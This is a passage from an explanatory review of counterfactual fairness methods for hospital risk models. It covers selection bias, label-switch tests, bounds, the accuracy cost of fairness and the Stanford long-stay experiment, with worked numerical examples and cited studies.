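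Fawkes and colleagues found that nearly all the causal fairness models they reviewed treat the background variables as independent and assume that nothing else in the model influences the sensitive attribute. Together these assumptions imply that the men in the data, had they been women, would on average look like the women in the data. That is reasonable in a randomized trial, where chance decides who gets the treatment. But most men who attended college in the 1950s would probably not have done so as women, and so would have no college grades. Likewise, some women who went to the hospital with harmless chest pain would have stayed at home as men, and would have no hospital record.

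Fawkes and colleagues also derived a condition that selection must satisfy for such a model to produce correct counterfactuals. For every kind of patient, the chance of entering the data as a man, divided by the overall chance for men, must equal the corresponding ratio for women. In the chest-pain example, the overall chances are 60% for men and 80% for women. Patients with a serious cause always enter the data, so their ratios are 1/0.6 = 1.67 for men and 1/0.8 = 1.25 for women, and the condition fails.

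This leads to a simple test. Its limit is the overall chance of entering the data for the sex that enters less often, divided by the chance for the other sex, which is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 here. If any kind of patient of that sex enters the data with a higher probability than the limit, the usual models cannot be right. The example fails the test because men with a serious cause are certain to enter. Fawkes and colleagues applied the test to Adult, a popular income dataset drawn from a census. The limit for women was about 0.48, but the dataset included every woman in the census who met certain rules about hours and earnings, so no model of the usual kind could be correct. A hospital could try the same check with a condition such as hip fracture, for which nearly everybody is admitted, though passing would not show that the model is right.

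Fawkes and colleagues argue that if the condition fails, a predictor that is fair under the usual kind of model guarantees only demographic parity. They restricted their analysis to birth sex because they did not think the assumption was reasonable for race, even in the general population.

Researchers often narrow the sample further. In *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times*, Wang, Sambamoorthi and colleagues (2025) studied 173,856 visits to an emergency department in Texas. They excluded patients who left before triage was complete and visits that lacked information such as race, insurance or vital signs. If uninsured patients are more likely to leave early, those who remain are not typical of uninsured patients.

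A laboratory result exists only if somebody ordered the test. Suppose doctors test 80% of men with chest pain for heart damage but only 50% of women, and every woman who was tested would also have been tested as a man. Then 60 of every 100 untested women would have been tested if they were men. If doctors skip women at random and 20% of tested women are positive, 12 of those 60 would have tested positive. If doctors mostly skip women who look well, only 2% of the untested women might be positive, which would make it about 1 of the 60. The women's records would look the same in both cases, and adding more records of untested women would not help tell them apart.

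Race labels in health records are often coarse. Wang and colleagues' records divide patients into non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic Black, Hispanic, non-Hispanic Asian and "others". *AI alignment in medical imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, 2026) used only Asian, Black and white patients. A label such as "Asian" covers people with very different ancestry, diets and migration histories. Suppose one label covers two equally large groups, and belonging to the category raises a laboratory value by 10 in one group and has no effect in the other. A regression would estimate an effect of 5. Subtracting 5 from everyone's value would be correct on average but wrong by 5 for every patient. A larger sample would only make the estimate of 5 more precise.

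**Biased outcomes.** A predictor can satisfy the criterion and still predict the wrong thing, because the criterion does not involve the outcome. In the earlier example, doctors miss more heart attacks in women than in men. If 10% of each sex have a heart attack, and doctors diagnose 90% of the men's but only 60% of the women's, the recorded rates are 9% and 6%. With equal numbers of men and women, a fair predictor trained on these records gives both sexes an average risk of 7.5%, which removes the difference between them but is too low for both. If doctors also tend to miss heart attacks without chest pain in both sexes, the fair predictor will learn to give low risks to patients without chest pain.

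Cost is a similarly misleading outcome when a hospital wants to know who needs care. Rosenblatt and Witter used synthetic data to imitate a well-known study of racial bias in an algorithm that predicted spending. Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Removing the effect of race from predicted costs would help with that difference, but a patient of any race who lives far from a clinic would still cost little and so appear healthy. Measuring illness directly would be better.

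### Sensitivity analysis

One response to hidden causes is to estimate how much unfairness they could produce. In the law-school test described earlier, Kilbertus and colleagues measured how unfair a predictor becomes if it assumes independent error terms but the errors are correlated. With two error terms, the worst case is at the largest correlation the analyst allows, and with more, an optimization program looks for the worst combination within the limit. The analyst can also choose the largest acceptable unfairness and work out how much correlation would produce it. Someone who knows the field then has to judge whether that much hidden confounding is plausible, because the data generally cannot identify the correlation.

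In the law-school data, negative correlations widened the gap less than positive ones did. The gap jumped near zero correlation, then grew only slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a small error in the form of their equations caused the jump. If so, part of the apparent sensitivity to confounding comes from the choice of equations.

The method, as presented, covers hidden causes shared by two entries in the record, such as the inherited condition in the heart example, but not those shared by race and the rest of the record. It also does not model which patients end up in the data. These two omissions may well be the larger problems for hospital records.

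### Fairness in several models at once

The method in *When Worlds Collide* makes one predictor approximately fair in each of several competing causal models, because exact fairness in all of them can rule out every useful predictor. In the laboratory example, suppose one expert believes that X = U + 0.8A and another that X = U + 0.4A. A linear predictor wX + vA has a gap of 0.8w + v in the first model and 0.4w + v in the second. Both gaps are zero only if w and v are zero, so the only linear predictor that is exactly fair in both models is a constant.

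If we allow a small gap ε, we can set v to −0.6w. The gap then has size 0.2w in both models, so w can be as large as 5ε. With ε = 0.1, for example, the predictor can be 0.5X − 0.3A. When the record does not determine the counterfactual exactly, the method allows the gap to exceed ε with probability at most δ. Training adds a penalty for each model in which the gap is larger than ε, and increases the weight on the penalties until the limits hold. In the experiments, the limits had to hold for 95% of the people in the data.

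The experiments used two models of law-school grades and two models of reoffending. The predictors lost accuracy as the permitted gap shrank, but even under strict limits the reoffending classifiers were clearly better than a constant prediction. Using several causal models helps when experts disagree about a few specific arrows or equations. It doesn't protect against an error that all the models share, such as ignoring selection into care.

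### Bounds

Wu and colleagues' method finds the smallest and largest effects across all mixes of response types that could have produced the data. These are the narrowest bounds its assumptions permit. The method requires the causal graph but allows hidden common causes and equations of any form.

In the example with four types, the method gives no useful answer for a woman with the diagnosis, because her expected prediction could fall by anything from 0 to 10 points if she were a man. The range is narrower for a man with the diagnosis. At most 40 of every 60 such men would also have the diagnosis if they were women, so their predictions would fall by an average of between 3.3 and 10 points. The hospital can therefore be sure that this risk model is unfair to some patients, but it cannot identify them.

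Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, calculated intervals for real data. They studied COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and reduced every variable to two values. They used an algorithm to find graphs compatible with the data and background knowledge to exclude some arrows. They then sampled thousands of models that fit the data and computed the effect in each. The table shows how much the probability of a high score would change for defendants with a given record.

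| Change | Charge | Earlier offences | 95% interval (points) | Width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 to over 30 | Misdemeanour | More than two | +3 to +37 | 34 |
| Under 30 to over 30 | Felony | More than two | +1 to +25 | 24 |
| Female to male | Misdemeanour | Two or fewer | +8 to +47 | 39 |
| Female to male | Felony | Two or fewer | −6 to +31 | 37 |
| Female to male | Misdemeanour | More than two | −36 to +7 | 42 |
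| Female to male | Felony | More than two | −41 to −2 | 39 |

Four of the six intervals exclude zero, so the method can sometimes establish the direction of an effect. But an effect of 8 points would call for a very different response from one of 47. For younger defendants with two or fewer earlier offences, the calculation did not produce a stable answer.

For race, the estimated effect is exactly zero only because the graph has no causal path from race to the score. Rho and colleagues conclude that COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race, but they also find a spurious effect of 23 to 28 points, which they think should count as unfair. In both COMPAS models in *When Worlds Collide*, race affects the score directly. Whether the score can violate counterfactual fairness therefore depends on the choice of graph.

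The intervals reflect uncertainty from the limited number of defendants and from the variety of models that fit the data equally well. More data reduces only the first. The intervals leave out the most extreme 5% of the sampled models, so they are not worst-case limits. When models fit the data equally well, how often each one appears in the sample depends on the starting assumptions of the calculation.

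The method would be hard to apply to a full health record. For the analysis of sex, Rho and colleagues needed hidden variables with at least 65 (2^6 + 1) possible values. If 20 yes-or-no variables were linked by hidden causes in the same way, the minimum would be 1,048,577 (2^20 + 1). The Stanford network had hundreds of thousands of inputs.

### Averaging over uncertain graphs

Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, let an algorithm propose the graphs. Some automation is necessary because even ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs. They draw many random resamples of the data and run a program that searches for graphs compatible with each resample, subject to restrictions such as "nothing in the record causes sex". They then fit equations to every graph and use each graph to generate one counterfactual per person. They report the average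 share of predictions that change and how much this share varies between graphs.

In a test on simulated data with a sensitive attribute and two other variables, 100 resamples produced 327 graphs when the researchers gave the program no background knowledge. When they added one uncontroversial fact, that the attribute came before the other variables, the number fell to 109. The added fact also reduced the standard deviation of one person's counterfactual scores from a logistic regression, from about 11 percentage points to about 2.

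But agreement between graphs does not show that they are right. The scores varied least when the researchers prohibited any arrow from the attribute to one of the variables. That restriction also reduced the average share of changed predictions, so an auditor who wrongly imposed it could report less unfairness with more confidence. The search program also assumes there are no hidden common causes or selection bias, two of the main problems with health records. The intervals therefore cover uncertainty about the arrows but not these problems.

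*When Worlds Collide* argues against averaging over causal models when training a predictor, because an average can hide a serious fairness violation under one of them. Reporting an audit's results for every causal graph would partly address this objection.

### Switching only the recorded race or sex

A much simpler test, which needs no causal graph, is to change the race or sex on the record and run the model again. Because blood pressure, diagnoses and every other entry keep their actual values, this measures only the direct effect of the attribute on the prediction. The earlier heart model that omits sex would pass with a gap of zero, although the true counterfactual gap was 3.2 points.

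The test can also rank models in the wrong order. In the laboratory example, the patient has A = 1 and X = 1.5, and her counterfactual version has A = 0 and X = 0.7. The switched record has A = 0 but keeps X = 1.5.

| Predictor | Patient | Switched record | Counterfactual patient | Gap in switch test | Counterfactual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and A | 1.20 | 1.50 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.50 |
| X only | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.76 |
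| U only | 0.95 | 1.75 | 0.95 | −0.80 | 0 |

The only counterfactually fair predictor does worst on the switch test because it uses A to remove A's effect on the laboratory value, while the predictor with the largest counterfactual gap gets a perfect score.

Wang and colleagues ran a switch test on their emergency-department model, which predicts waits of 30 minutes or more. They changed women to men, Black and Hispanic patients to white ones, and uninsured patients to insured ones, "keeping other features unchanged", and described this as an analysis based on Kusner and colleagues' definition. They report that the false-negative rate improved, but to the nearest percentage point it was 21% before and after every switch. Accuracy stayed at 75%. Without the switches, the false-negative rate was 24% for men and 18% for women.

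Even as a test of direct effects, this is hard to interpret. Accuracy can stay the same while many individual predictions change, if the changes correct as many errors as they introduce, and Wang and colleagues do not report how many predictions changed. Their model also uses language, mode of arrival and whether the patient has a primary care doctor, so a Hispanic patient who speaks Spanish becomes a non-Hispanic white patient who speaks Spanish. Such patients are probably rare in the training data, so the model's predictions for them may be unreliable.

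A chest X-ray has no race field to switch, but classifiers can recognize race from the image. Ma and colleagues therefore trained an image generator to change the race a classifier would recognize in each X-ray while keeping the anatomy and signs of disease the same. A separate classifier distinguished real images of two racial groups with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. After the generator converted one group's images, the AUROC fell to between 0.55 and 0.59, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

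They used these images to test 100 disease classifiers on each of two public collections. The test flagged about 96% of the classifiers that depended strongly on race and about 15% of those that depended on it least. It was designed for a false-alarm rate of 5%, but some classifiers in the second group did depend somewhat on race, so some of those alarms may have been correct. Real X-rays have no true counterfactuals to compare against, so Ma and colleagues also had to use their own generator to measure how much each classifier depended on race. If the generator accidentally changes a sign of disease, both the test and the measure used to check it could be wrong.

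The edited X-rays capture more than a switched label does, because everything in the image that reveals race is changed. But the edits are designed to keep the disease the same. If poverty or poor care caused a patient's enlarged heart, the heart stays enlarged in the edited image. Changing "woman" to "man" in a clinical note to test a language model has the same limitation, because the note still lists the woman's diagnoses and prescriptions and still lacks whatever her doctors failed to investigate.

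Fawkes and colleagues consider switching the attribute appropriate for one question, whether the same applicant would be accepted if her sex were different at the moment she applied. In a hospital, the corresponding question is whether a model treats an existing record differently because of the label on it. Switching the label is a good test of this, and hospitals can run it on a model they have bought without knowing how the model works. The test cannot show whether the record would have been different if the patient's attribute had been different.

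## The loss in accuracy that follows from the criterion itself

Even if a hospital had the correct causal model and could compute every patient's counterfactual exactly, enforcing counterfactual fairness would usually make its predictions less accurate. Kusner and colleagues acknowledged this in 2017, but they could measure the reduction in accuracy only for the predictors they had built, and a badly built fair predictor gives up more accuracy than fairness requires. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) derives the smallest loss that any counterfactually fair predictor can have.

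### The best fair predictor

Zhou and colleagues assume that the background variables U are independent of the sensitive attribute A, and that records X and U correspond one to one within each group. A patient's record and group then determine U, so every patient has exactly one counterfactual patient.

With two groups, the derivation takes a few lines. Consider everybody whose background variables equal u. Those in group 1 all have one record, those in group 0 all have another, and each record is the counterfactual of the other. A fair predictor must give both records the same prediction, c. Because U is independent of A, these people are split between the groups in the same proportions as the whole population, p₁ and p₀. If their average outcomes are m₁ and m₀, their expected squared loss is

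p₁(m₁ − c)² + p₀(m₀ − c)² + a part that does not depend on c

This is smallest when

c = p₁m₁ + p₀m₀

The best unconstrained predictor would output m₁ and m₀ for the patient and the counterfactual patient. The best fair prediction is therefore the average of those two outputs, weighted by the groups' shares of the population. This average is also best under cross-entropy, a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

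This average is also the best prediction of Y from U alone, so the FairLearning algorithm would produce it too, given enough data and a flexible enough model. The advantage of averaging is that a hospital can apply it to a model it already has. If the counterfactual records are correct, the averaged predictions are fair however bad the original model is.

To get the excess risk, put c back into the loss. The fair prediction misses m₁ by p₀(m₁ − m₀) and m₀ by p₁(m₁ − m₀). Squaring these errors, weighting them by group size and averaging over all values of U gives

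excess risk = p₁p₀ × E[(m₁ − m₀)²]

The product p₁p₀ is the variance of A. For cross-entropy, the excess risk is the conditional mutual information I(A; Y | U), which measures how much information A adds about the outcome once U is known. Both expressions are zero if A has no effect on the average outcome at any value of U; otherwise, the loss remains even with unlimited data and computing power.

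The one-to-one assumption is strong for health records. Suppose that 60% of men and 45% of women have a certain diagnosis, and that the record contains only this yes-or-no entry. A one-to-one correspondence would have to match the men with the diagnosis to an equal share of women, either those with the diagnosis or those without it, but these groups are 45% and 55% of women. Zhou and colleagues expect that exact correspondence is unnecessary in practice if the record contains a lot of information about U.

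*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* drops the assumption by letting the record also contain chance events. Its best fair predictor ranks the patient by unconstrained prediction among people of the same group and background. It then averages the predictions at that rank in each group, again weighted by group size. But this predictor is hard to learn. In the worst case, no method can reduce the squared distance between the learned predictor and the ideal one faster than in inverse proportion to the cube root of the sample size, so halving that squared distance takes at least eight times as many patients.

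### A small average loss can hide large errors in each group

In the laboratory example, the unconstrained prediction is U + 0.5 for patients with A = 1 and U for the others. The groups are equally large, so the best fair prediction is U + 0.25 for everyone. This raises the squared error by 0.25 × 0.5², or 0.0625. If the noise in the outcome has variance 1, the unconstrained predictor reduces the squared error from 2.0625 (for a constant prediction) to 1, and the fair predictor loses about 6% of that improvement.

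The fair predictor is calibrated overall but not within each group. Among all patients with a prediction of 0.95, the average outcome is 0.95, but it is 1.2 for those with A = 1 and 0.7 for those with A = 0. Every prediction is, on average, 0.25 too low for patients with A = 1 and 0.25 too high for those with A = 0.

The fair predictor keeps the ranking within each group, because A adds the same amount to everyone's outcome, but it ranks patients less accurately across groups. If we pick one patient from each group at random, the fair predictor reverses the unconstrained order about 14% of the time. In each reversal, the patient with A = 1 has the worse expected outcome (a higher Y), but the fair predictor gives the higher prediction to the patient with A = 0.

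Unequal groups make the average loss smaller and its distribution more lopsided:

| Share of patients with A = 1 | Best fair prediction | Error for A = 1 | Error for A = 0 | Excess squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | U + 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 10% | U + 0.05 | −0.45 | +0.05 | 0.0225 |
| 1% | U + 0.005 | −0.495 | +0.005 | 0.0025 |

With a 10% minority, the total loss in accuracy is about a third of what it is with equal groups, but 90% of it falls on the minority. Predictions for those patients are almost twice as inaccurate as they are with equal groups, which a hospital would miss if it looked only at the average.

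The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose that men have a 24% risk of some outcome, that women with the same background variables have a 16% risk, and that there are equally many of each. The fair prediction is 20% for both. The Brier score rises by 0.25 × 0.08², or 0.0016. If every patient has this same background, the score rises from 0.1584 to 0.1600, about 1%, and cross-entropy also rises by about 1%. Few people would worry about a change this small, but among 5,000 men and 5,000 women, the model predicts 1,000 cases in each group, when there will be about 1,200 among the men and 800 among the women. Each group is miscalibrated by 4 percentage points, and the Brier score rises only slightly because it squares errors, which makes moderate ones small.

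### Partial fairness and separate paths

A hospital could also enforce the criterion only partly. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* proves that the best way to do this, under its measure of unfairness, is to mix the unconstrained prediction with the best fair one. In the laboratory example, an equal mix is U + 0.25A + 0.125. The counterfactual gap falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the excess loss is 0.0156, a quarter of the 0.0625 under exact fairness. Halving the gap therefore adds a third as much loss as removing the rest of it. This is a good argument for stopping short of exact fairness, particularly as nobody can compute a patient's counterfactual exactly.

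The loss also depends on whether the criterion removes the total effect of A or each path separately. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, split the excess loss into contributions from the direct, indirect and spurious effects. To apply their approach to the laboratory example, suppose that the laboratory value itself causes the outcome, so that Y = X − 0.3A + noise. This produces exactly the same data as before. The direct effect of A is now −0.3, the indirect effect through X is +0.8, and the total is still 0.5. For predictors of the form wX + vA plus a constant, the results are:

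| Effects removed | Best linear predictor | Excess squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| Direct only | X − 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| Total (counterfactual fairness) | X − 0.8A + 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Direct and indirect, each separately | 0.25 for everyone | 1.0625 |

Under counterfactual fairness, the predictor can keep the laboratory value because its direct use of A can cancel A's indirect influence. If the direct and indirect effects must each be zero, a linear predictor cannot use the laboratory value, and the loss in accuracy is 17 times larger. Removing only the direct effect loses the least accuracy, but it widens the total counterfactual gap from 0.5 to 0.8.

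On real datasets, Plečko and Bareinboim found that fairness and accuracy almost always conflicted. They point out that studies reporting no trade-off often enforce equalized odds or calibration. Equalized odds permits perfect predictions, and calibration permits the best available ones, so a good model can satisfy either criterion with little loss of accuracy. Counterfactual fairness rules out both kinds of prediction if the protected attribute affects the outcome.

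### Errors in the counterfactual patient

Zhou and colleagues also bounded the damage from wrong counterfactuals. Suppose that every estimated counterfactual record is within a distance ε of the true one, and that a change of one unit in the record changes the unconstrained prediction by at most L. Then the mean absolute counterfactual gap of the averaged predictor is at most Lε. Its squared loss exceeds that of the best fair predictor by at most

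p₁p₀L²ε² + 2p₁p₀Lε × E|m₁ − m₀|

For cross-entropy, the extra loss is at most Lε, with L now limiting how fast the log-odds change.

In the laboratory example L is 1, and a mistake of 0.2 about the effect of A on the laboratory value is enough to reach these limits:

| Assumed effect on laboratory value | Prediction for patient | Prediction for counterfactual patient | Gap | Excess loss over unconstrained predictor |
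|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.05 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.0225 |
| 0.8 (correct) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 1.0 | 0.85 | 1.05 | −0.20 | 0.1225 |

Overestimating the effect of A nearly doubles the loss in accuracy and reverses the unfairness. Underestimating it makes the predictor more accurate, because some of the effect remains in the predictions. A hospital that chose between causal models by the accuracy of the resulting "fair" predictor would therefore tend to choose models that remove too little of the effect.

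The bound is reassuring only if ε is small for every patient, and ε cannot be determined from hospital records. L may also be large if a single diagnosis can change the model's prediction substantially.

A record in which only the sensitive attribute has changed is an extreme case of a wrong counterfactual. *CAFP* (2026) averages a model's outputs for the attribute's two values and leaves the rest of the record unchanged. In the laboratory example, this gives X − 0.15, the predictor that removes only the direct effect. It predicts 1.35 for the patient and 0.55 for the counterfactual patient. The method therefore loses accuracy and has a larger counterfactual gap than the original model.

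### Simulations

Zhou and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with A and U as the only causes of the record:

X = A + U

Y = X + U + noise, or Y = X³ + U + noise

Counterfactual fairness reduces accuracy much more in the cubic version than in the first. In the first version, A raises everybody's outcome by 1, so with equal groups the formula gives an excess loss of 0.25, or 6% of the improvement over a constant prediction. In the cubic version, A raises the outcome by 3U² + 3U + 1, which is 1 for a patient with U = 0 and 19 for a patient with U = 2. The excess loss is 10.75, or 21% of the improvement. Because the formula averages squared differences, a minority of patients on whom A has a very large effect can account for most of the loss.

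Zhou and colleagues compared their averaged predictor with a model trained on U alone and with an older method that averages the two records before making a prediction. Given the true counterfactuals, all three had a counterfactual gap of zero, and the averaged predictor had the lowest error. A predictor based on U could in theory do equally well, so its higher error reflects how well the models learned from a finite sample. When they added random errors to the counterfactuals, all three methods became less fair and less accurate, but the averaged predictor remained the best at every level of noise. When the errors had a constant bias, it was still the most accurate but no longer the fairest.

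They had more trouble on data resembling the law-school survey, with sex as the sensitive attribute, where they had to estimate the counterfactuals. A model trained only on real records may predict badly on estimated counterfactual records, which can differ from anything in the training data. They therefore added the estimated records to the training data, each with the real student's grade. This version had lower error than the two older methods at the same level of unfairness.

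A later experiment on the law-school survey, reported in *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2026), lets us check the formula on real grades. The sensitive attribute was race, divided into white and non-white. An ordinary linear model had a mean squared error of 0.758 and a mean counterfactual gap of 0.723. Averaging the predictions reduced the gap to zero and raised the error to 0.828. If the gap is the same for every student, as it is when both the causal and predictive models are linear, the formula gives this increase of 0.070 when about 16% of the students are non-white. Averaging would then move predictions by only 0.12 for white students but by about 0.61 for non-white students, a very large change that the 9% increase in average error does not show.

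### Learning fairness from invented datasets

Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *FairPFN*, tried to do without a causal model supplied by the user. They generated about 1.5 million random causal models, drew a dataset from each, and computed what the outcomes would have been with every arrow leaving the sensitive attribute removed. They then trained a neural network to predict these "fair" outcomes from the biased data. To apply the network to a new dataset, the user only has to specify which column is the sensitive attribute.

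In 40% of 600 further simulated datasets, no competing method was both fairer and more accurate than FairPFN, although some competitors had access to the true causal quantities. On the law-school survey and the Adult income data, the average effect of race on FairPFN's predictions was below 0.01, with accuracy comparable to that of an unconstrained model. The largest gap for any individual law student was under 0.05. For Adult, the paper gives the largest gap as below 0.2 in one place and 0.75 in another, so some people may be treated unfairly despite the small average effect.

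FairPFN's predictions were close to a plain average of the factual and counterfactual predictions. On the real datasets, they differed from that average by a mean of 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.04. This fits the theory of Zhou and colleagues, since a network trained to accurately predict outcomes free of A's influence should be close to the best fair predictor.

But FairPFN does not solve the problem that different causal models can produce the same records. It relies on the causal models that its designers chose to generate, and the researchers had to assume a causal graph to measure its fairness on real data. It also behaves like an ordinary classifier if another variable in the causal model influences the sensitive attribute. That limits its use for race, which shares causes with income and neighbourhood. On datasets with fewer than 250 rows, effects of the sensitive attribute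 as large as 0.2 sometimes remained. When FairPFN removed the effect of race from the law-school predictions, their correlation with sex increased.

### Fair ranges instead of fair predictions

Guldogan and colleagues make the range around a prediction fair without changing the prediction itself. Their method builds on conformal prediction, which turns a model's outputs into sets that contain the true outcome with a chosen probability. For a 90% range, one calculates the model's errors on patients not used to train it and finds the distance within which about 90% of those errors fall. The range extends that distance on either side of a new prediction.

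For each possible outcome, the fair version calculates the error of the patient's prediction and the error of the counterfactual patient's prediction, then combines the two, for example by averaging them. The patient and the counterfactual patient therefore get the same range. This guarantee needs the same two assumptions as Zhou and colleagues' result.

Guldogan and colleagues tested the method on the law-school grades and on a set of short biographies, from which a model had to predict each person's profession from a list of 28. Gender was the sensitive attribute for the biographies. Disparity is the part of the two worlds' combined range where their individual ranges do not overlap.

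| Method | Grades: width of range | Grades: coverage | Grades: disparity | Professions: number in set | Professions: disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 2.85 | 89.8% | 0.41 | 3.31 | 0.20 |
| Union of the two worlds' ranges | 3.57 | 94.4% | 0 | 3.88 | 0 |
| Averaged predictions, then conformal | 2.96 | 89.7% | 0 | 3.47 | 0 |
| Fair conformal, using the mean | 3.11 | 90.0% | 0 | 3.49 | 0 |

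The law-school ranges became 9% wider with the fair conformal method but only 4% wider with averaged predictions. A likely reason is that the conformal method ignores group sizes. It centres its ranges for grades on the midpoint between the two predictions, which is the wrong place when one group is much larger. Guldogan and colleagues present not needing the groups' shares as an advantage of their method, but hospitals nearly always know them.

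When the researchers added noise to the counterfactuals, the disparity of the fair conformal ranges rose to 0.03 for grades and 0.11 for professions, still well below that of the ordinary ranges. The method leaves the single-number prediction as accurate and as unfair as before, so it helps only if doctors act on the range and ignore that number.

The 90% coverage guarantee applies to all patients together. In the laboratory example with a 10% minority and noise of variance 1, a 90% range around the best fair prediction would contain the true outcome for about 87% of the minority. Wider ranges would account for the extra uncertainty, but the minority's ranges would still be centred too low.

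### When the measured loss comes from biased data

The results so far come from testing a model on the same kind of data it learned from. If that data is biased, a fair predictor may look less accurate than it is.

The men discussed earlier have a recorded risk of 24% and the women 16%. If both sexes really have a 24% risk and doctors miss a third of the cases in women, the fair prediction of 20% has a Brier score 0.0016 worse than the unconstrained predictions when scored against the recorded diagnoses, but 0.0016 better when scored against the true cases. It does better against the true cases because an error of 4 points for everyone raises the score less than an error of 8 points for half the patients. Still, 20% is too low for both sexes, as in the earlier example of missed heart attacks.

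Anthis and Veitch proved that in some cases the most accurate fair predictor in biased data is the most accurate predictor of any kind in an unbiased population. They assume, as before, that the association between A and Y is purely spurious and that nothing in the model influences A. The theorem covers two situations:

- The association arises because the outcome affects who enters the data, and the outcome is equally common in the data and in the unbiased population.
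- The association arises because the predictors affect who enters the data.

The proof compares the average outcome given W in the biased data and in the unbiased population, where W is again the part of the record that A does not affect. In the biased data, this average is the best fair predictor. In the unbiased population, it is the best predictor of any kind, because A carries no further information about the outcome once W is known. Selection on the predictors does not change the average. Selection on the outcome does not change the distribution of W among sick people or among healthy people, so by Bayes' theorem the two averages are equal if the disease is equally common in both populations.

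This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues. Their formula also gives a loss of zero in the unbiased population, because A makes no difference to the outcome there once W is known.

The condition about how common the disease is will often fail in medicine. In the earlier example of laboratory tests, 10% of both rich and poor people had the disease, and sick people were more likely to get tested. With equal numbers of rich and poor, about 24% of the tested patients have it. If a model trained on these patients used wealth, it would give people with the positive marker a risk of 61% if they were rich and 82% if they were poor. A fair model would give both 69%. In the whole population, the correct figure is 44% for both. The fair model removes the spurious difference, but its risks are far too high until somebody adjusts them to the population's disease rate.

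Whether the loss is an artefact also depends on which patients the hospital will use the model for. If it will use the model only for patients whom doctors have chosen to test in this way, 61% and 82% are the correct risks, and replacing them with 69% is a real loss of accuracy. If it plans to screen everyone, the difference in risk between rich and poor patients is an artefact of testing.

Anthis and Veitch's experiment on income data, with a simulated group and simulated biases, gave the following shares of correct predictions:

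| Added bias | Biased data: unconstrained | Biased data: fair | Unbiased data: unconstrained | Unbiased data: fair | Unbiased data: model trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 82.8% | 77.0% | 80.3% | 82.0% | 86.7% |
| Selection on the label | 87.7% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Selection on predictors | 86.6% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 86.8% |

With selection on the label, the fair predictor appeared to lose 1.6 points but gained about 1 point on unbiased data, where it matched a model trained on that data. With selection on predictors, it lost no accuracy on either the biased or the unbiased data. Measurement error caused the largest apparent loss, 5.9 points. On unbiased data, the fair predictor was 1.7 points better, but still 4.7 points worse than a model trained on correct labels. The theorem gives no guarantee for measurement error, because the result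 depends on how the recorded labels came to differ from the true ones.

The theorem also does not apply when sex or race really changes the risk of disease, including through blood pressure or poverty. The fair prediction of 20% is then wrong for both men and women, in any population. The hospital cannot tell from its records alone whether the loss in accuracy is real or an artefact, so it needs other evidence, such as a study that tested everyone for the disease.

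## The Stanford experiment on long hospital stays and deaths in hospital

The formulas for the loss in accuracy assume that the counterfactual patients are correct. Pfohl and colleagues were the first to measure the loss on a hospital's own records, where a model has to generate those patients. They used the Stanford cohort of 129,633 adults to predict stays of seven days or longer (20.1% of patients) and death before discharge (2.3%). For each outcome, they treated race, sex and age in turn as the sensitive attribute, which made six experiments. They thought the original criterion was unsuitable for this kind of prediction, so in all six experiments they replaced it with a new one, individual equalized counterfactual odds.

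### The argument for a different criterion

Pfohl and colleagues start from how much a prediction benefits the patient. A perfect prediction has a benefit of 1, and errors reduce it:

V = 1 − α₀ · P(flagged | Y = 0) · P(Y = 0 | x, a) − α₁ · P(not flagged | Y = 1) · P(Y = 1 | x, a)

Here α₀ is the harm from a false alarm, such as the side effects of an unnecessary treatment, and α₁ is the harm from a missed case. Among patients with the outcome, the benefit is 1 − α₁ × the false-negative rate, so two groups benefit equally only if their false-negative rates are equal. Among patients without it, the groups benefit equally only if their false-positive rates are equal. Equal benefit for patients with the same outcome is therefore equivalent to equalized odds.

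Equalized odds only concerns group averages, so a model can satisfy it and still treat some individuals much worse because of their race. Counterfactual fairness applies to individuals, but it guarantees equal benefit only if everybody is better off being flagged, whatever happens to them later. That may be true of people who want a loan, but it isn't true of healthy patients who get a treatment they don't need.

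Suppose a man will die in hospital but would have survived as a woman. Counterfactual fairness requires the same prediction in both worlds, so a yes-or-no prediction must either miss his death or raise a false alarm about her. Individual equalized counterfactual odds makes an exception for such patients and requires equal predictions only where the outcomes are equal:

P(Ŷₐ(U) | X = x, Yₐ = y, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′(U) | X = x, Yₐ′ = y, A = a)

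A perfect predictor satisfies this condition however strongly sex affects the death rate.

Pfohl and colleagues admit that their benefit formula oversimplifies. It leaves out what patients want, how many of them the staff can treat, and whether treatment helps some more than others. It also assumes the recorded outcome is correct. The researchers think equal precision or calibration may be a better goal where staff can respond to only a few alerts.

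The abstract of the preprint by Pfohl and colleagues describes the new criterion as extending equalized odds "to an individual level". The abstract of the version they published in conference proceedings in August 2019 omits those words but is otherwise almost identical. The narrower published claim suits the experiment better, since nobody can check what an individual's outcome would have been.

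### How the model generates counterfactual patients

The assumed causal graph has four arrows. The background variables U and the sensitive attribute A each affect the record X and the outcome Y. There is no arrow from X to Y, so the record predicts the outcome only because both depend on U and A. Pfohl and colleagues adapted this design from *Fairness through Causal Awareness* (Madras and colleagues, 2018), which used a similar graph to estimate how treatments affect individuals.

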